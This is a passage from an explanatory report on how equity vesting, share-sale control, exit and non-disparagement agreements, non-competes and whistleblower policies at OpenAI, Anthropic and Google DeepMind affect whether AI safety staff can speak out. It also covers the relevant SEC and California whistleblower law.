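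Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. The company did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, according to *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times report.

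No published document settles whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. Aschenbrenner's account is much more detailed than OpenAI's, and he volunteered some facts that don't flatter him, including that he had not at first remembered who received the document. He also admitted that he could have been more diplomatic, and colleagues agreed. In a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, Goldman (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his readiness to annoy senior managers. OpenAI may have had several reasons for wanting him gone.

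Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him "right before my cliff", so none of his stock had vested. The company still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed its exit papers. He refused, explaining that "freedom is priceless".

OpenAI did not owe Aschenbrenner this equity, so its offer was closer to ordinary severance than to the threat Kokotajlo faced. Aschenbrenner called it "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on a signature, but said a severance agreement might be another matter. A court would probably be more willing to enforce his agreement because OpenAI was offering something new in return. But by signing, he would have given up the same freedom to speak. When Patel suggested that someone who had signed could not have given the interview, Aschenbrenner replied, "Quite possibly not."

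Aschenbrenner also had unusual prospects outside OpenAI. Within two months of his dismissal, he published a long essay on the future of AI and launched an investment fund backed by the founders of the payments company Stripe. Goldman reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. He could not have known it would do so well, but he had reportedly met some of his backers years earlier. Most safety researchers who turned down a million dollars would have had much less to fall back on.

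### Who chooses the leaving date

Kokotajlo chose when to resign. An employee in his position can wait for a cliff to pass or another month's stock to vest, and can talk to a lawyer and a spouse before giving notice. Aschenbrenner could not choose his timing because he was dismissed. American employers can generally dismiss staff at any time, and vesting stops when they do.

This makes internal dissent riskier than it looks from the vesting schedule. A researcher who plans to stay for four years may think of the whole grant as theirs, but they will receive all of it only if their managers keep them on. The risk is greatest just before a cliff. If the million dollars that OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner was the first year's portion of a four-year grant, he also lost about $3 million in later vesting, whether or not he signed.

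There is no evidence that OpenAI timed Aschenbrenner's dismissal to avoid his vesting cliff. Its offer of equity afterwards suggests that saving money wasn't the main aim, although firing him before the cliff let it attach conditions to stock he would soon have owned outright. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, his colleagues could draw a lesson from knowing that he had taken a security concern to the board and lost his job before any of his stock vested.

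Staff departures in 2026 again included both resignation and dismissal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first stock would have vested. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for what it called a "breach of trust".

### The right to warn letter

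On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, while Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

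Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed the letter gave their names, but none of the four current employees did. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation. Nanda signed openly while working at another AI company, but he wrote that he had nothing specific to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed partly to show that the letter wasn't aimed only at OpenAI.

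The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments had so little oversight of them. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies, and ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, which many AI risks don't involve. The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles.

**No bans on criticism.** Companies would promise not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers more than cancelling, so a company would break this promise if it left a critic's units untouched but shut the critic out of tender offers. OpenAI's May memo had not ruled that out. The principle would also stop a company from offering a dismissed researcher new money or unvested stock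 for silence about risks. But its ban on financial retaliation covers only vested benefits, so a company could still fire a critic and end their vesting.

The right to warn letter calls for companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. Anonymity would also protect unvested stock, because a company can't easily fire someone it can't identify. It would help less where only a few people could have written the complaint. Aschenbrenner had already shown his memo to colleagues and managers, so sending it to the board anonymously would hardly have concealed his identity.

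**Open criticism.** Staff could raise concerns about risks with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. A company that accepted this could not discipline an employee simply for writing to the board, and it would have to read its confidentiality agreements more narrowly. But the promise to "support a culture of open criticism" would be hard to enforce, because an employee who received a smaller stock grant the next year might never learn whether criticism was the reason.

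The right to warn letter called on AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until one was created.

This would override part of the confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had left in force when it released former staff from other terms. It also affects equity, because Hilton pointed out that under OpenAI's joining agreements, anyone fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality, had risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI had withdrawn that clause by then, but an employee who disclosed secrets could still lose their job and unvested stock, and might be sued.

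Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported whistleblower protection in general but objected that the last principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in product launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

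Achiam had a point, since the signatories did not define an "adequate" process or say who would decide whether it had failed. But a company could largely remove the risk by building a reporting system that its staff trusted. Saunders and Ziegler said this was the aim, and companies might have little reason to build such a system if employees had no other option when it failed.

OpenAI did not commit to any of this in its reply. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She added that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A hotline could meet part of the request for anonymous reporting, but Held did not say that its reports went to regulators or an independent organisation. OpenAI's promises in May had already partly met the first principle.

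### The people who signed and stayed silent

Kokotajlo's case shows that at least one employee took the threat to vested equity seriously and refused to sign anyway. It doesn't show how many others wanted to refuse, because those who signed could have thought the agreement harmless, had nothing critical to say, or badly wanted to speak but needed the money. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner also weren't typical employees. Kokotajlo thought a catastrophe more likely than not, which made the right to warn about it unusually valuable to him, and he wrote that his family would be fine without the equity.

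What happened after OpenAI withdrew its threat to equity in May 2024 is rough evidence that other restraints also kept former staff quiet. If the threat had been the only restraint, many should have spoken once it was gone. Twelve days after the release memo, only seven former OpenAI employees signed the open letter, two of them anonymously.

It is a weak test, however, because twelve days is a short time, the organisers may not have asked everyone, and someone could want to criticise OpenAI without supporting all four principles. Some people also came forward more slowly. Lessig told Gazetteer SF in June that he represented 15 former employees, five more than a week earlier, and that they still worried about legal liability if they spoke.

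The anonymous signatures of current staff are also hard to interpret, because an employee who fears dismissal may be worried about losing unvested stock, salary, reputation or the chance to keep working on a problem they care about. The letter refers only to "various forms of retaliation", and nobody has published the signatories' individual reasons.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. Some may have found jobs that made up for the stock they lost, but unvested equity did not keep them at the company. Few of them criticised OpenAI publicly. They had already lost their unvested stock, so it can't explain their silence after leaving, but those who still held vested units needed OpenAI's permission to sell them.

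## OpenAI's control of share sales and the end of its vesting cliff

OpenAI decided who could sell in its tender offers, so a former researcher might own $5 million in vested units and still struggle to pay a lawyer. This control gave the company leverage over former staff even after it promised in May 2024 never to cancel their units.

Exclusion from a sale costs less than cancellation because the owner keeps the stock. Suppose the researcher would take $3.5 million in cash today over $5 million in units that they can't sell until the company lists on a stock market. Being shut out of every sale until then costs them $1.5 million, or 30% of the units' value. Call that fraction *d*. The earlier calculation about signing the exit agreement then needs only a small change. Staying quiet is the better financial choice if

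*p* × *d* × *E* > *V*,

where *p* is now the chance that OpenAI would exclude a critic, *E* is still the value of the vested units and *V* the value the person puts on being free to criticise. If *p* is 10%, speaking out has an expected cost of $150,000. That could deter someone with only a mild criticism to make, but it is far less than the cost of losing the units altogether. It also depends on how long the person would have to wait for another chance to sell.

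### How former staff fared in the sales

*Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, before mid-2024, OpenAI's tender offers were harder for former employees to join and penalised those who had gone to competitors. This seems to conflict with what OpenAI told Vox, that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The two accounts could both be true if the penalty was a lower limit on how much they could sell or a worse place in the queue. OpenAI could also exclude anyone from a sale, as it had threatened to do to one former employee who refused to sign.

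OpenAI also controlled the timing of sales, so anyone counting on the money had to wait if it delayed one. It had planned one sale for 2023 but completed it in February 2024, at a valuation of $86 billion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported.

In June 2024, after criticism of these rules, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would "participate equally" in its annual sales. That December, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. Goldman reported that about 400 current and former employees were eligible, that their stock had to be more than two years old, and that each could sell up to $10 million worth.

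The terms still favoured people who had stayed. If staff offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first and could all sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI assured former employees of only $2 million. A researcher who held $10 million in eligible stock and resigned in November, just before the December sale, might have had to keep $8 million of it until the next sale, about ten months later. Eligible stock came to about $2 billion, so if everyone had tried to sell all of it, $400 million would have gone unsold, all of it held by former staff. The real effect was probably smaller, because some people prefer to keep their shares, but anyone thinking of resigning had a reason to wait until the sale was over.

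For a critic, the $2 million minimum may matter more than the $10 million limit, since $2 million would pay for several years without a salary, even after tax. Rivals could apparently sell too, since Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions for the December sale.

There seems to be no public case of OpenAI excluding a critic from a share sale since mid-2024. But the June change was a company policy, which OpenAI could revise before any later sale. It isn't clear whether it also gave up its legal right to choose who can sell.

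Current and former staff also needed OpenAI's permission to donate their equity. In November 2025 the company let them donate eligible equity to charity again, about 18 months after first telling them to expect a donation round, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). A researcher who had pledged most of their wealth to charity therefore depended on the company's goodwill much as a seller did.

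### Larger sales in 2025 and 2026

| Sale | Buyer | Amount | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold stock in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and that about 75 people sold the maximum. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others averaged roughly $8 million each, enough for most people to live on without another job.

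OpenAI had approved the sale of $10.3 billion in stock, but only about two-thirds of it was sold, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Investors had asked for the higher limit, so the most likely explanation is that many employees chose to keep their shares. If so, a rule giving current staff priority would have made little difference to former staff in that sale.

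The two-year condition may have mattered more. For many employees, October 2025 was their first chance to sell since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. The Decoder says the condition required holding the shares for two years, whereas Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, says it required two years at the company. Someone who left after a year could still qualify under the first version by waiting, but under the second they never could and would have to hold their stock until a listing.

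OpenAI sought no outside investors for the August 2026 buyback, according to the Chinese business news report *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (Yicai, 2026). Investors' demand had helped set the size and terms of the earlier sales, but this time OpenAI, which chose the sellers, was the only buyer.

OpenAI's four main share sales, counting the one in February 2024, came about ten months apart. Regular sales make staff less dependent on the company, because a researcher who has already sold $10 million in shares has much less to fear from being excluded from later sales. They reduce dependence less for someone about to become eligible, who has a large payment coming within months and good reason to avoid trouble until it arrives.

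OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between December 2024 and August 2026, though the share price rose somewhat less because the company issued new shares. A critic excluded from the first sale but admitted to the last would have received several times as much money by selling later. Nobody could have counted on that in 2024, and the delay would still have hurt anyone who needed cash for a house or a legal dispute.

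### Ending the cliff

OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was removing the cliff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first stock vested.

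Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, attributed the change to competition for researchers. Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. The two explanations are compatible, since a researcher who gives up unvested stock to change jobs won't want to spend six months at risk of ending up with none. But Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought the change was unlikely to spread to start-ups in general. Walker's article was published by Carta, which manages equity records for start-ups. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in 2026.

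Suppose a new employee receives $4 million in stock that vests monthly over four years, and the share price stays level. The cliff affects how much of the stock they keep only if they leave during the first year.

| Month of leaving | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 11 | $0 | $917,000 | $917,000 |
| 18 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

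If OpenAI had already dropped its cliff, Leopold Aschenbrenner would have owned most of a year's stock when it fired him, and the company would have had much less to offer for his signature. Ending the cliff also means a company can no longer avoid giving someone a year's stock by firing them just before it vests.

Ending the vesting cliff does little for employees who have been at OpenAI for several years. It also doesn't protect stock that hasn't vested. In the example, someone dismissed after 11 months still loses about $3.1 million of it.

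Removing the cliff also has the side effect of giving employees who leave early something to lose by criticising the company. Under the old rules, an employee who left after three months took no stock with them, so they had no financial reason to care about OpenAI's share price or its next tender offer. Now they leave better off, with some vested stock, but they probably can't sell it for at least another 21 months.

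### Retention awards

OpenAI also gave existing staff more reason to stay. In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. About 1,000 people, roughly a third of the full-time workforce, received one, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI To Award Million Dollar Bonuses To 1,000+ Staff* (2025).

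OpenAI's retention bonuses ran to several million dollars for top researchers and averaged hundreds of thousands for engineers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI offers special bonuses to retain AI talent* (2025) reports that OpenAI would pay them quarterly over two years and let staff choose stock, cash or a mix. Altman cited "movement in the market" for AI researchers.

A $4 million award paid in eight equal quarterly installments comes to $500,000 a quarter. Someone who resigned after two payments would give up $3 million, assuming OpenAI stops paying people who leave, as companies normally do with retention awards. Taking the award in cash wouldn't reduce that loss, but a safety researcher who did so would gain no extra stake in the share price and wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to spend the money.

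These sums are larger than what staff gained from the end of the cliff. In the example above, removing the six-month cliff saves a departing employee at most about $417,000, and only if they leave in the first six months. Fore saw OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock per employee in 2025 as an effort to retain staff, and contrasted it with Google's average before its 2004 listing, about a quarter of a million dollars in today's money. Most OpenAI employees probably stood to lose more money by leaving after the changes in 2025, although those leaving in their first six months stood to lose less.

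Large grants don't always keep people from leaving. Axios reported that Meta spent heavily to recruit leading AI researchers and that several soon left, some for OpenAI. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that a research scientist might receive $2 million to $4 million in stock at a start-up that had reached its fourth main funding round. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for an offer like that can recover much of what its grants would have paid.

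### The planned stock market listing

By December 2026, new OpenAI employees earned stock without a vesting cliff, and former employees could sell in tender offers. The last reported limit on sales was $30 million, in October 2025. These arrangements matter most while the company is private, and its listing date has moved several times.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation*. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing and said it was putting safety first, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes'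 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by the start of December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027.

The prospect of a listing already weakens the threat of exclusion, because former staff will be able to sell without OpenAI's permission once any lock-up ends. If a critic expects to wait about a year to sell, *d* may be 10% rather than 30%, which would cut the expected cost in the first example from $150,000 to $50,000.

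Waiting to sell still carries a risk. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Tender offers also make it easier for the company to delay a listing, because they give staff cash in the meantime. If OpenAI keeps holding tender offers every ten months, the next will fall around June 2027. If the listing is delayed beyond then, former employees who need to sell will again depend on OpenAI to let them take part in a tender offer.

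## Exit terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic faced questions about its own exit agreements a few weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from theirs. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He was relying on private information. He knew of no case of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

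In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a post on the same forum, Nanda confirmed that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He received a cash payment and had no equity that the company could threaten to take away. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement, but Nanda did not contest the ban on criticism. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the money.

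Nanda and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so the ban covered accurate criticism. It exempted disclosures protected by UK whistleblower law and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches, but a critical blog post would normally have broken it. A separate clause required both sides to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential.

Nanda was still bound by both clauses when he signed the right to warn letter in June 2024 and wrote that he had nothing specific to warn about at Anthropic. Readers could not have known that a different answer might have put him in breach of contract. He was probably sincere, because after he was released from the clauses he still called himself broadly a fan of the company. His main criticism was that it was willing to build more capable models and so speed up the race between companies.

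### What Anthropic admitted

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the LessWrong discussion that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He conceded that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June.

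That date is nine days after OpenAI's release memo, so the OpenAI controversy probably prompted the change. Anthropic had begun making the change before anyone publicly accused the company, but had not announced it.

McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Critics objected that the secrecy terms were perfectly clear, and Nanda's agreement supports their objection. McCandlish then wrote that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the accusation that his first statement was a lie. He may instead have been unaware of the terms because he had not read the severance papers.

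His answer freed everyone who had signed to say so, and he promised that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. He made no such promise about other criticism, such as criticism of the company's lobbying or treatment of staff. Nanda asked for a complete release and got one. He encouraged others to write to the company too, though he couldn't guarantee that it would release them all. The number who asked isn't publicly known.

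Anthropic said it would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements. It released Nanda from his obligations entirely, whereas OpenAI's general release had excluded former staff with mutual clauses.

### Severance instead of vested stock

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked to sign | Departing staff generally | Staff offered severance, and some new hires outside the US |
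| Cost of refusing on departure | Vested equity | Severance pay |
| Secrecy clause | Yes | Yes, in at least one agreement |

Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so most people who resigned from Anthropic probably never saw the clause. One who left in mid-2023 reported receiving no such agreement. But Anthropic's practice still mattered, because people whom a company pushes out after a dispute are among the most likely to criticise it.

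Refusing also cost much less than at OpenAI. Severance is usually a few weeks' or months' pay and, unlike the loss OpenAI threatened, does not grow with the company's value.

McCandlish's assurance that nobody had risked losing vested equity did not cover permission to sell it, which still mattered while Anthropic was private.

Anthropic later put part of McCandlish's answer in writing. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main document on catastrophic risks, the company committed to an anonymous process for staff to report breaches of the policy. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would have to allow safety criticism and let signers disclose that it existed.

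The promise makes a former employee's silence on safety easier to interpret, but it concerns contracts and does not protect unvested stock. Anthropic can also rewrite it. The 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, and Anthropic revised the document twice in April 2026.

### Google DeepMind's paid waiting periods

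Google DeepMind's former staff can sell their Alphabet shares on the open market, so the company has less power over their equity. In 2025 the complaints were about where its staff could work next.

Some of Google DeepMind's UK employees had non-compete clauses, which barred them from joining rivals such as OpenAI and Microsoft for a set time after leaving. Chang and Hsiao report that the bar lasted up to six months, or a year for senior researchers, and that the company paid full salary throughout. A former employee called a year's wait "forever in AI," as quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

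Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, urged staff not to sign non-compete clauses and called them an "abuse of power", according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. He worked for Microsoft by then, so he had an interest in recruiting DeepMind staff. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, according to ITC.ua's *Google pays salaries to AI engineers for a year after dismissal*.

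Whether staff can be bound by a non-compete depends on where they work. California bans non-competes. UK courts enforce them only if they are no wider than the employer's legitimate interests justify, according to *Labour markets in the spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. A year-long non-compete is hard to justify if a researcher's knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months, but few people would want to test that in court while a new employer waited. The UK government published a working paper on reforming non-competes in November 2025.

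Waiting can be expensive even on full pay. Suppose a senior researcher who earns $300,000 has an offer from OpenAI of $400,000 in salary and $1 million a year in stock. Sitting out a year on the old salary would cost the researcher $1.1 million. The researcher may also get fewer shares if the price rises. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 70% between October 2025 and August 2026. If the share price rose that much, a grant of the same dollar value would contain about 40% fewer shares.

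A non-compete restricts a researcher much less if they leave to criticise the company, because writing an article is not working for a competitor. In most cases, neither is a job at a university, a charity or a government testing body. The researcher also receives up to a year's income during the waiting period while looking for such a job.

The salary could still discourage some researchers from criticizing Google. If the waiting period is "garden leave", as TechRepublic describes it, the researcher remains an employee, with an employee's duties to the company, until it ends. Google might stop paying someone who attacked it in public during those months. In the example, the researcher would risk at most $300,000, and the risk would end after a year.

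Non-competes probably do more to weaken dissent inside the company. Safety researchers have some bargaining power because a rival might hire them next month. If the rival has to wait a year, managers have less reason to take a threat to quit seriously.

### The lifetime ban on criticism in London

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff in London were also protesting against a non-disparagement clause. Many had signed it as a condition of being hired, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One told the Post that even if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

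The clause in the older contracts has no end date. Google answered that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new hires now sign different terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026) reports that the ban in the new contracts ends when employees leave. The staff want Google to amend the old contracts too. Google would lose little by agreeing if it does not intend to enforce the clause against former employees.

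These reports don't connect the clause to stock. A candidate who refused it risked losing the job offer, and a former employee who breaks it risks a lawsuit but keeps their Alphabet shares. Equity matters more for current staff, who remain under the ban even in the new contracts and would lose their unvested stock if Google dismissed them for breaking it.

At least one person has left Google DeepMind and criticised it at length. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a 2026 essay, explains that its author resigned after concluding that the restrictions in a Google contract were even weaker than OpenAI's. The author did not quote private conversations without permission, and acknowledged that this meant cutting material that would have supported the argument. Open criticism is therefore possible, but one example is little evidence of how safe it would be for someone under the older London terms.

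### Published whistleblowing policies

No leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy until OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), or AIWI, a non-profit group that supports insiders at AI companies, called on the other companies to publish their policies and then to show how well the policies worked. More than 35 signatories backed the campaign. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

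Anthropic complied in part that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside platform. Reports go to Jared Kaplan, the responsible scaling officer, or to the company's president if they concern Kaplan. Both are co-founders, so a report that could lower Anthropic's value goes to someone with a very large stake in the company.

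AIWI praised Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from a scandal or regulators. That praise is generous, since a California law requiring large AI developers to have anonymous reporting channels took effect within weeks of publication. Anthropic also committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, which AIWI said no other frontier AI company had publicly done.

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and found that it addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations significantly or in part. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still published no such policy, and none appears to have done so since.

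OpenAI's new policy covers a broader range of safety concerns. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) defined them as violations of law or company policy and sent complaints about business decisions back to the teams responsible. Now employees can escalate any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, and the concern may reach a board committee. OpenAI (2026) also promises that staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", without telling the company first. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so most employees who took confidential evidence to a journalist could still lose their jobs and their unvested stock.

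Neither version of OpenAI's policy mentions equity, vesting or share sales. The 2026 version defines retaliation as "any adverse action" against someone for raising a concern, which is broad enough to include a smaller stock grant or exclusion from a tender offer. But it excludes "performance management", and a manager could describe a smaller grant that way. It also has no provision for restoring unvested stock to anyone OpenAI wrongly dismisses.

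The policy protects former employees even less. It covers people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and only the European Union appendix extends protection to former employees and shareholders, where EU law requires it. Elsewhere, OpenAI could exclude a former employee who has criticized it from a share sale without breaking its own policy.

It isn't clear that employees could enforce these promises. AIWI found no binding language that would make OpenAI's ban on retaliation enforceable beyond what the law already requires. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had made a related point about the earlier policy: OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses may lose large future payouts. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), AIWI founder Karl Koch argued that OpenAI's dismissals that autumn showed the danger of relying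 on companies' own rules. AIWI had praised the new policy nine months earlier.

AIWI advises employees to check their equity agreements for clawback terms before they report anything. In its campaign, it asks companies for whistleblowing policies, so a company could comply and still keep its equity and exit documents private. Listed companies normally have to file their main stock plans with the US securities regulator, so Alphabet's plans are public, and Anthropic's have been since November 2026. OpenAI will not have to file its plans until it lists.

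## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

OpenAI's 2026 policy lets staff report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. Two years earlier, anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using its contracts to prevent such reports. They filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of stock and other investments, and wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. They wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from speaking about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

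### The 2024 complaint and OpenAI's answers

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made staff keep the agreements secret and give up SEC rewards for useful tips.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). A contract can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC penalised the engineering company KBR on that basis in 2015, although KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the people who had signed. The whistleblowers cited that case to argue that OpenAI deserved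 a penalty even though it had withdrawn its exit terms in May 2024. OpenAI's private ownership did not exempt it either, because the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, under the same rule in 2023.

The rule covers only reports of possible securities law violations. OpenAI could not lawfully stop an employee from telling the SEC that the company had misled investors about safety testing. But the rule does not protect an employee who tells a newspaper that a lawful product is dangerous. A fine under the rule also does not restore anyone's lost stock.

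In a letter to Altman on 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to remove any terms it could use to penalise public critics, including its power to keep them out of tender offers (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon replied on 31 July, promising that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, NDTV reported. He also repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the question about tender offers. OpenAI could have given a better answer, because it had told staff in June that current and former employees would participate equally in its share sales.

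The next day, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked Altman for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. A low number would have been hard to interpret, since an employee who wanted to report the company would be unlikely to ask its permission first.

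OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded that the company's policy protected reports to any government agency. She added that the company had voided non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Her statement did not mention the exception for mutual agreements in Kwon's letter. Grassley's staff had asked for the company's employment agreements twice in July and had not yet received them. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, questioning whether the federal government needed to intervene, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

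The SEC doesn't normally comment on investigations, and there seems to be no public sign that it acted on the complaint. It still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it penalised the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in an SEC investigation but made them give up any reward. The whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using a similar term.

### California's law for AI safety staff

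The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has protected whistleblowers at developers of the largest AI models since 1 January 2026. It protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

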